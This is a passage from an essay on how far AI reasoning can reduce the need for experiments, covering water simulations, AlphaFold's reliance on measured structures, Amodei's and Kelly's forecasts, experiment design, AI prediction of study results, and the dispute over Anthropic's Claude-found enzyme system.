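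The calculations also start from the crystal structure of ordinary ice, which people learned from X-rays. Someone who had never seen ice would have to find that structure too, and calculation can help. *Phase equilibrium of water with hexagonal and cubic ice* (2021) reports that SCAN correctly predicts that ordinary ice, which has hexagonal crystals, is more stable than a cubic form. But choosing between two candidate structures is easier than thinking of them.

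The melting point is hard to calculate because it depends on a tiny difference between two large energies. Melting ice takes about 62 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per molecule, so near the melting point the difference in free energy between ice and water changes by only

62 / 273 ≈ 0.23 meV

for each degree. Pulling a water molecule apart into separate electrons and nuclei would take about 2,080 electronvolts, or nine million times as much. Most of a method's error cancels, because the same molecules occur in the ice and in the water, but an uncancelled error of 10 meV is enough to move the melting point by more than 40 degrees.

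Hydrogen nuclei cause a further difficulty because they are so light that quantum mechanics blurs their positions, which affects ice and water slightly differently. Ice made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, melts at 3.8 degrees Celsius, and ice made with tritium, which is heavier still, melts at 4.5. Heavier nuclei blur less, so the blurring must lower the melting point. Only MB-pol predicts this correctly, while all four DFT methods predict that the blurring raises the melting point by between 7 and 19 degrees.

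Li and colleagues expected MB-pol to do best because it rests on the more exact theory. A chemist without a thermometer would therefore have had grounds to prefer the best of the five answers, which is a point in favour of reasoning. But she would still have been 11 degrees out, and even MB-pol depends partly on measurements of water. Its description of a single molecule comes from a calculation that its developers adjusted to fit measured spectra.

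Agreement with experiment can also mislead. In 2019 another group used revPBE0-D3 with a different neural network and got 267 K, six degrees too low. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 267 and their own 303 almost entirely to the training data. The 2019 data included no ice. If they are right, the earlier network came close to the measured value because its errors happened to offset those of revPBE0-D3. Li and colleagues' network also has an error. According to *Training Dataset Matters for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), it makes liquid water 3.5 per cent less dense than a direct simulation with the same DFT rule does.

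O'Neill and colleagues modelled liquid water with coupled-cluster accuracy while reducing the computing needed for the training data from 1.6 million processor-hours to about 15,000. They started with a DFT network and trained a second network on the difference between DFT and coupled-cluster theory in clusters of up to about 23 molecules. The combined model gives the density of water to within 1.4 per cent between 250 and 330 K and predicts that water is densest at 280 K, compared with a measured 277 K.

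To check their work, O'Neill and colleagues made the clusters larger until the calculated density stopped changing. This check requires no measurements of water. It was needed because, when they refined the set of mathematical functions that represent the electrons, the density fell by 10 per cent at one step, more than the difference between water and ice.

### titotal's objection

titotal, who had argued that three frames of an apple would not reveal general relativity, later made a different objection about machines that already know the laws. Yudkowsky had imagined a superintelligence that designs proteins which assemble themselves into tiny factories, and that gets this right almost at once. titotal replied that the machine would have to approximate, like everyone else, and that approximations make mistakes.

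titotal's example is the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. A simple version of DFT often gets it wrong by a factor of two. A better method called GW is still 8 per cent out for diamond, which is about as simple as a material can be. Suppose that a computer needs one minute to treat 100 electrons with the simple method and 100 minutes with GW. The first method's cost grows with the cube of the number of electrons and GW's with the fourth power, so 10,000 electrons would take two years with the first and 19,000 years with GW. titotal concluded that nobody can currently guarantee an error below 1 per cent for an arbitrary material.

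The numbers apply to present methods, and a cleverer theorist might find better ones. titotal expected machine learning to make calculations faster but no more accurate than the DFT data behind them. O'Neill and colleagues have since shown a way round that limit for water, by training a model on small clusters calculated with a more exact theory. titotal's stronger point is that even with an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation, someone could not calculate the band gap of the piece of silicon on their desk without also knowing its impurities.

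One reader's reply, probably the best, was that the equations for a protein are as hard to solve as those for a band gap, and earlier approximations were poor, yet Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein shapes far better than anything before it. Another reader added that a problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that matter, and that the proteins found in nature may be the easy cases because evolution has kept those that fold reliably. titotal answered that AlphaFold shows only that this problem was easier than people had thought.

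How good the reply is depends on how AlphaFold makes its predictions.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds, and its shape largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its folded shape leaves a pocket for a molecule containing iron, where the iron can pick up and release oxygen.

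Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme called ribonuclease, using urea and a chemical that breaks the four sulphur links in its chain. The enzyme stopped working. When he removed both chemicals, it folded up again and regained nearly all its activity. The links join eight amino acids in pairs, and there are

7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105

ways to pair them, only one of which is right. When Anfinsen let the links form while the urea was still present, the enzyme had about 1 per cent of its normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. Without urea the chain found the right pairs by itself. He concluded that under normal conditions the sequence of amino acids determines the structure, which is the arrangement with the lowest free energy.

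If so, someone who knows the sequence and the laws of physics could in principle calculate the shape, though not in practice by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, arrangements. Checking them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. The American biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that real proteins, which often fold in less than a second, must reach their shape without trying every arrangement.

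A simulation can follow that route. In 2011 a team at D. E. Shaw Research in New York simulated 12 small proteins that fold unusually fast, and the chains folded into shapes close to the measured ones. The team used Anton, a supercomputer built solely for such simulations. It calculated the movement of every atom in steps of a few millionths of a billionth of a second, and covered roughly ten microseconds of a protein's motion in a day. At that rate, simulating a protein that takes one second to fold would take about 270 years.

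These simulations are the closest thing in biology to deriving a shape from laws, but they treat atoms as charged balls joined by springs instead of solving Schrödinger's equation. Chemists adjusted the strengths of the springs and charges to fit quantum calculations and laboratory measurements.

### What AlphaFold learned from

DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold 2 on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Measuring a structure usually means growing a crystal of the protein and analysing how it scatters X-rays. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) states that a single experiment of this kind can take months and cost thousands of dollars. If each structure took three months, the training data represent more than 40,000 years of work.

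According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the program predicts a new structure by first searching databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lining them up. These sequences contain clues about the protein's shape. Suppose the 20th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and touches the 75th, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes the 20th negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless the 75th becomes positive. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, so when two positions show this pattern, they probably touch.

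The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and one for all the pairs of positions in the chain, and repeatedly uses each to revise the other. It can also use the measured structures of related proteins as templates. The last stage turns the table of pairs into coordinates for the atoms and estimates how accurate they are. During training, the program compared its output with measured structures and adjusted millions of internal numbers to reduce the difference. The designers built in some geometry, such as the lengths of chemical bonds, but the network does not calculate forces or follow the chain as it folds.

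AlphaFold infers protein structures from past experiments, including the natural experiments of evolution, which eliminated proteins that didn't work. Shalyt and colleagues accordingly list it as a new capability, not as the discovery of a law. The inference is still remarkable, because DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for over 200 million proteins, more than a thousand for every structure in the training data.

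AlphaFold shows that accurate predictions are possible even when the underlying equations are intractable. It doesn't show that a clever enough machine could have predicted protein structures without data from crystallography. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found some evidence that the network had learned a little physics. Given several candidate shapes for a protein and no related sequences, it could often identify the one closest to the real shape. But it had learned to do this from measured structures too.

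### Proteins unlike the training data

CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, tests such programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. One of its scores averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the size of an atom.) A prediction with percentages of 75, 92, 98 and 99 scores 91. AlphaFold 2 raised the best median score above 90 in 2020.

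In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) review the 2024 round, CASP16, in which 110 groups took part. They think the predictions for most single proteins now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that, for every target, at least one group predicted the general shape correctly, though individual programs still did badly on some. In a few cases the predictions suggested corrections to the measured structures.

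Predictions were worse where there was less evidence to learn from, as with antibodies. An animal's immune system makes new antibodies during its lifetime to fit whatever has invaded it, so an antibody and its target have no long history of evolving together. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 per cent of the protein complexes were very difficult, especially those with antibodies, and each participating group got only about a quarter of the difficult ones right.

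The structure of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, was even harder to predict. Nearly all the predictions were poor unless laboratories had already measured a related structure, and neural networks did no better than older methods. RNA may be inherently harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that far fewer structures exist to train on. In 2024, the Protein Data Bank released just 116 structures containing only RNA.

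Two later results fit this explanation. An open-source relative of AlphaFold did much better than models trained on public data after a group of drug companies trained it on more than 20,000 of their own unpublished structures, according to IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which relays a report in *Nature*. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that write their own code. According to an automatic summary published with the paper, the agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much less well when they could not.

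More recent systems may have reduced some of these weaknesses. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a Chinese team came first in several categories of CASP17, including immune complexes, with a system that runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. The system did better than its competitors in those categories, but it could still predict many antibody structures incorrectly.

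Many proteins also have more than one shape, although Anfinsen assumed a single working structure for each sequence. Some switch between two or more shapes as they work, and parts of others never settle. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and a group accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the state of the art here "still very poor" and say it is hard to tell whether a program has worked out a second shape or reproduced a similar one from its training data.

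Mutations also test this, because changing one amino acid hardly alters the sequence but can ruin the protein. In the 2022 round, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make two copies of a protein exchange parts. That year, however, Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters reported that AlphaFold 2 predicted normal-looking structures for mutated proteins known to lose their shape. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs with a cruder change. They took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place with others that could not. The programs still put the ATP in its old position, although a chemist who understood why it binds there would have expected it to leave.

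For a drug or a poison, what matters is often how strongly it binds. Hemlock kills because its poison, coniine, binds to a receptor that muscles need in order to respond to nerves. CASP16 asked groups to rank small molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein. The best ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That amounts to putting about

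(1 + 0.42) / 2 = 71 per cent

of pairs in the right order, where tossing a coin would get 50. The organisers then gave the groups the measured structures, showing where the atoms of each molecule and protein were, and asked them to try again. They did no better.

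## Forecasts that AI will need far fewer experiments

Programs are still poor at ranking molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein, so chemists have to test the molecules in a laboratory. Forecasts of very fast medical progress assume that AI will either remove much of this testing or make it much faster. In the best known forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* lists some of the results he imagines, such as preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases. Such forecasts depend partly on how far better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments that science needs.

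### Amodei's five limits

Amodei has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and can direct work in laboratories. He doubts that it would transform the world within days. But Amodei finds it equally implausible that a shortage of data and social obstacles would leave such an AI with very little to add. He asks instead how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else is scarce, as extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He names five things that might be scarce or fixed:

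- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent ones would do drastically better.
- Complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, very far ahead.
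- People. Laws, clinical trials and habits slow things down, often for good reasons.
- The laws of physics, which no amount of intelligence can change.

He expects the first four limits to loosen over time, at least partly, because an AI could work on them. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator. He also thinks that most progress in biology depends on a few discoveries, roughly one a year, many of them tools for measuring or changing cells. He argues that more talent could make these discoveries ten times as frequent.

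Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He has a point, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. In Pfizer's trial of its Covid vaccine, 162 people fell ill in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, a difference large enough to see without subtle statistics.

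Amodei was even open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The two rates are closer than they seem, but a single year leaves much less time for experiments that must be done one after another. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human failings and existing laws as bigger obstacles than he does.

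Amodei's forecast had changed little by 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again wrote that powerful AI might be one or two years away, or considerably further. In 2024 he had thought it could arrive as early as 2026, so the earliest date has slipped by about a year. As evidence of progress, he cites METR, a research organisation, which found that one of Anthropic's models could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability. METR's tasks are mostly programming, where a test takes minutes, much less time than a study of ageing in mice.

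That September he told the United Nations that "profound progress" against ancient diseases was possible soon, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). By then his company had its own biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company's new way of doing research required one.

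### Kelly and the speed of thought

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had attacked much bolder forecasts in his 2008 essay "Thinkism". He quoted a scenario much like the one titotal later criticised, in which an AI orders self-assembling proteins by email and receives them by courier two days later. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief behind it, that enough intelligence can solve such problems by thinking. He expected a superhuman AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would ask. But he thought it would still have to build prototypes, watch them fail and try again, and that defeating death would take experiments on many generations of living things.

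Kelly later argued that people would still have to check the results of experiments on a simulated body against a real one, because a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and the missing part might matter.

Ageing is his best example, but even there a larger trial can replace some of the waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug lowers the yearly death rate of 70-year-olds from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. In a one-year trial with 100 people in each group, about two would die without the drug and one or two with it, which is too small a difference to show whether the drug works. With 10,000 in each group, there would be about 200 deaths against 150. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(200 + 150) ≈ 19, so a gap of 50 is good evidence that the drug works. A large trial can therefore detect in one year an effect that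 a small one would need decades to detect. But a one-year trial can't show whether the drug still works, or has begun to do harm, after twenty years.

A formula usually named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl shows how much faster thought can achieve by itself. If thinking takes a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

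Consider a ten-year project with five years of thinking followed by five years of experiments. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 years, a gain of about 1.8 times. If thinking takes no time at, the project still takes five years, a gain of 2 times. A tenfold gain would mean finishing in one year. Researchers would then also have to fit the five years of experiments into that year, by running fewer experiments, faster ones or more of them at the same time. Amodei's forecast implies a gain of between 5 times (50 years of progress in 10) and 20 times (100 years in 5).

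In some projects thinking takes much less than half the time. The drug company Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, less than 1 per cent. Moderna could design it so quickly because researchers had already spent years on related viruses, and an AI might have saved more time there. Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic told Tech Brew (2025) that even very good tools for designing drugs leave "90 steps" before a drug reaches the market.

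Some comparisons of speed include time spent waiting as well as time spent thinking. Anthropic gave its model Claude the raw files from a laboratory's chemical analysis, and Claude produced a report within 25 minutes. The laboratory's own report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, a chemist needs only 30 minutes to an hour to do such an analysis by hand, so most of the four days must have been spent on something other than the analysis.

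### Ten tests or a thousand

The best reason to expect more than a doubling is that a better thinker might choose different experiments, whereas Amdahl's formula treats them as fixed.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 samples of soil bacteria makes a useful antibiotic, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Someone who tests them singly may need 1,023 tests, after which the last sample is the only one left, and will need about 512 on average. But she could also mix extracts from half of the samples and test the mixture. Whatever the result, it rules out 512 samples. The next test leaves 256, and since

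1,024 = 2¹⁰,

ten perfect tests always find the right one.

She can also run all ten tests in the same week, so planning reduces the waiting as well as the number of experiments. To do this, she numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary and makes ten mixtures. The first contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only the first and fourth mixtures kill the target microbe, she wants sample 1001000000.

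Real tests are seldom this good. If each gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it supplies about 0.53 bits instead of one, and she will need about 19 tests on average, however well she designs them. Mixing 512 extracts also dilutes the antibiotic 512 times, perhaps too much for it to kill anything. She can also get the wrong answer if she is wrong about what is possible. For example, if she assumes that only one sample makes an antibiotic but samples 1 and 2 both do, the ten results will point to sample 3, which makes none.

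In 2004 Ross King and colleagues in Britain described a laboratory robot that chose its own experiments to work out which yeast genes perform which steps in making certain amino acids. It grew yeast strains, each missing one gene, on different mixtures of nutrients, and chose each experiment by its cost and by how well it would divide the remaining hypotheses. Reaching a given accuracy this way cost about a third as much as always doing the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. However, the robot drew its hypotheses from a model of the chemical pathway that King's team had given it.

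### Almost no experiments

Some writers on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the alien-message puzzle, expect AI to need far fewer experiments than Amodei predicts. One view is that a superintelligence could work out much of physics from a few minutes of video.

This claim is more plausible than the one about three frames of an apple, because a few minutes of ordinary life contain many accidental experiments. In a video of a playground, a child and an adult on swings of the same length swing at nearly the same rate, which is the kind of evidence Galileo took from pendulums to argue that light and heavy bodies fall equally fast. A swing four times as long as another takes about twice as long to go back and forth. A puddle shows ripples and reflections, and a rainbow shows that light of different colours bends by different amounts. The AI could also find a law in the first minute of video and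 test it on the second. But some parts of physics, such as the forces inside a nucleus, have no effect that the AI could separate from everything else in the picture, and it could not use the video to choose between two theories that predict the same pixels.

Another view is that once the laws of nature are known, experiments mainly save computation. With a powerful enough computer, a chemist could use Schrödinger's equation to calculate what happens when two liquids mix, and wouldn't have to mix them. The success of the coupled-cluster models of water partly supports this view.

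Biology needs a second kind of observation, however, because the laws of physics permit an enormous number of organisms and do not determine which ones evolved. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about six billion bits, which researchers had to read from actual DNA.

### Wolf's good student

In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, doubts Amodei's forecast for a different reason. Wolf was an excellent student who could guess what his examiners would ask. When he began a doctorate, he discovered he was a mediocre researcher, because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks present methods train AI models to be the same sort of student, and will produce "yes-men on servers" instead of the geniuses Amodei predicts.

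Wolf agrees with Amodei that a few great discoveries matter most, but he thinks they come from asking questions nobody else has asked, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Tests of AI models mostly consist of hard questions with known answers. Even a brilliant move in the board game Go solves a problem set by the rules, and Wolf would be more impressed by an AI that invented a game as good as Go. In the antibiotic example, the halving method finds the right sample quickly if it is among the 1,024, but Wolf worries that the important answer won't be among the candidates.

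Amodei and Wolf both use the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had noticed its odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA 25 years earlier. Amodei infers that more intelligence would have produced the tool sooner, while Wolf infers that the field lacked someone to ask the right question.

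Their accounts leave out much of the work in between. When Japanese researchers reported the repeats in 1987, nobody knew what they were for. In 2005, after laboratories had sequenced many more viruses, several groups noticed that the pieces of DNA between the repeats matched viral genes. In 2007 researchers at the food company Danisco showed by experiment that bacteria gain resistance to a virus when they acquire such a piece. Charpentier and Doudna needed further experiments to find which molecules do the cutting. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed that the repeats were a defence, but she would have had few viral sequences to compare the DNA with.

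Wolf wrote early in 2025 that AI models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. He also expected elegant new proofs soon but said they wouldn't count as paradigm shifts, so OpenAI's theorem about fluids does not refute him. The simulated rooms are closer to what he asks for. GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed that a law had been altered in them, although nobody had told it.

### Predicting results in advance

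If an AI could reliably predict the result of an experiment, nobody would need to run it. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested how well language models predict results in neuroscience, using a test called BrainBench. They took 200 summaries of recently published studies and had experts write a second version of each with a changed result, such as activity in a brain region going down instead of up. Test-takers had to pick the real summary. Language models were right 81.4 per cent of the time on average and 171 neuroscientists 63.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Counting only the fifth of human answers that came from the best-qualified people raised the neuroscientists' score to only 66.2 per cent.

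The models might have read the real summaries in training. To check, the team compared how predictable each text was to a model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that a model has memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address, is far more predictable than its complexity would suggest. The team found no sign that the models had memorised the BrainBench summaries.

The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because somebody had already designed the experiment and narrowed its result to two possibilities. It is still possible to estimate how much the models' forecasts are worth. An experiment with two equally likely results supplies one bit. A forecaster who is right 81.4 per cent of the time supplies

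1 + 0.814 × log₂ 0.814 + 0.186 × log₂ 0.186 ≈ 0.31 bits

beforehand, and one who is right 63.4 per cent of the time supplies about 0.05. On this measure the models knew six times as much as the neuroscientists, but more than two-thirds of the information still had to come from the experiment.

Results in other fields vary. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as that of people's forecasts, and 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. The test used only papers published after the model's training data ended. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas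 was right 77 per cent of the time. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time and human experts 48.9 per cent, slightly below chance. Stronger models without the special training did no better than chance, so the ability came largely from training on the results of earlier experiments in the same field.

Forecasts of this quality are most useful for deciding what to try first. Jonah Cool of Anthropic described to Fortune (2026) the problem of a scientist who wants to do 100 experiments but has money for 10. If 20 of the 100 would succeed, ten chosen at random would give two successes on average. A forecaster who correctly identifies 81.4 per cent of the successes and 81.4 per cent of the failures would mark about 31 experiments as promising, 16 of them correctly, so ten chosen from that list would give about five successes.

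Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. To get ten that work, a laboratory would have to make 29 to 45 designs instead of 67 to 100. These are the company's own figures. If they are right, better design removed between a third and 70 per cent of the tests, but people still learned which designs worked by making and testing them.

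### The enzyme and the Copenhagen group

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude had made a biological discovery with only high-level direction from people. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Copies of the model Claude Mythos 5 worked without human help for 21.5 hours, searching a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. They collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes and sent the scientists 19 reports. One copy, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

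The enzyme comes from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, points out that it was already known. Anthropic claimed that the arrangement around the enzyme was new. This consists of a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a repeat, and the company named the whole system ART. Its scientists found in the laboratory that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. Amodei wrote that ART might be a new way of editing genes. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results did not demonstrate this.

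Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published their work. He had found the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent application lists him as an inventor. He says his group identified the RNAs and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by reanalysing data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria. Claude later used the same data. Mestre had also shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these drafts, though he accepts that the overlap may be a coincidence.

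Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. The Irish Times reports that journalists examined messages and figures from Mestre's group, which seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in the group's research. This material and another biologist's statement that many in the field knew of the work support Mestre's claim to have been first, but neither shows that the information reached the model that did the search. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that the model didn't need it. The researchers traced the remark about the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. But a model that had learned about jumbotrons could also respond to repeats, and might be more likely to look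 in the right place. To settle the matter, outsiders would need the training data or a second search by a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts.

Comparing his four years with Claude's 21.5 hours would be misleading, because the group did more in those four years than search a database. Anthropic itself estimates that an expert would need weeks to months for a similar search. If the search takes two months and finding out what the system does takes another two years (an invented figure), an instant search would shorten the whole project from 26 months to 24, making it about 8 per cent faster.

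Even the search depended on experiments. Other people had collected DNA from seawater and soil and sequenced it, and others had infected the bacteria and recorded the RNA. Claude, like Mestre, found something in their data that they had not reported. There may be much more to find this way, and AI can look for it without new experiments, but only in existing measurements.

### Laboratories that run themselves

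Several companies want to connect AI directly to experiments. Adaptyv Bio, which worked with Anthropic on the test of Claude's protein designs, describes a loop in which a general AI model plans the work, specialised programs design the molecules, and an automated laboratory makes and measures them. The results then go back to the AI.

This plan assumes that the useful measurements are quick. Testing whether a protein sticks to its target can take only days, so the loop can repeat many times a year. A loop that had to wait for a mouse to die of old age would take two or three years each time. The plan also assumes that the quick measurement predicts what people care about, but a protein may stick to its target perfectly and still be useless as a drug because the body destroys it.

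It also assumes that software can tell what the experiment produced. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that in 17 days their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The robots heated mixtures of powders, took X-ray patterns of the products, and tried another recipe when the software classified one as a failure. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues then examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that about two-thirds of its reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed.
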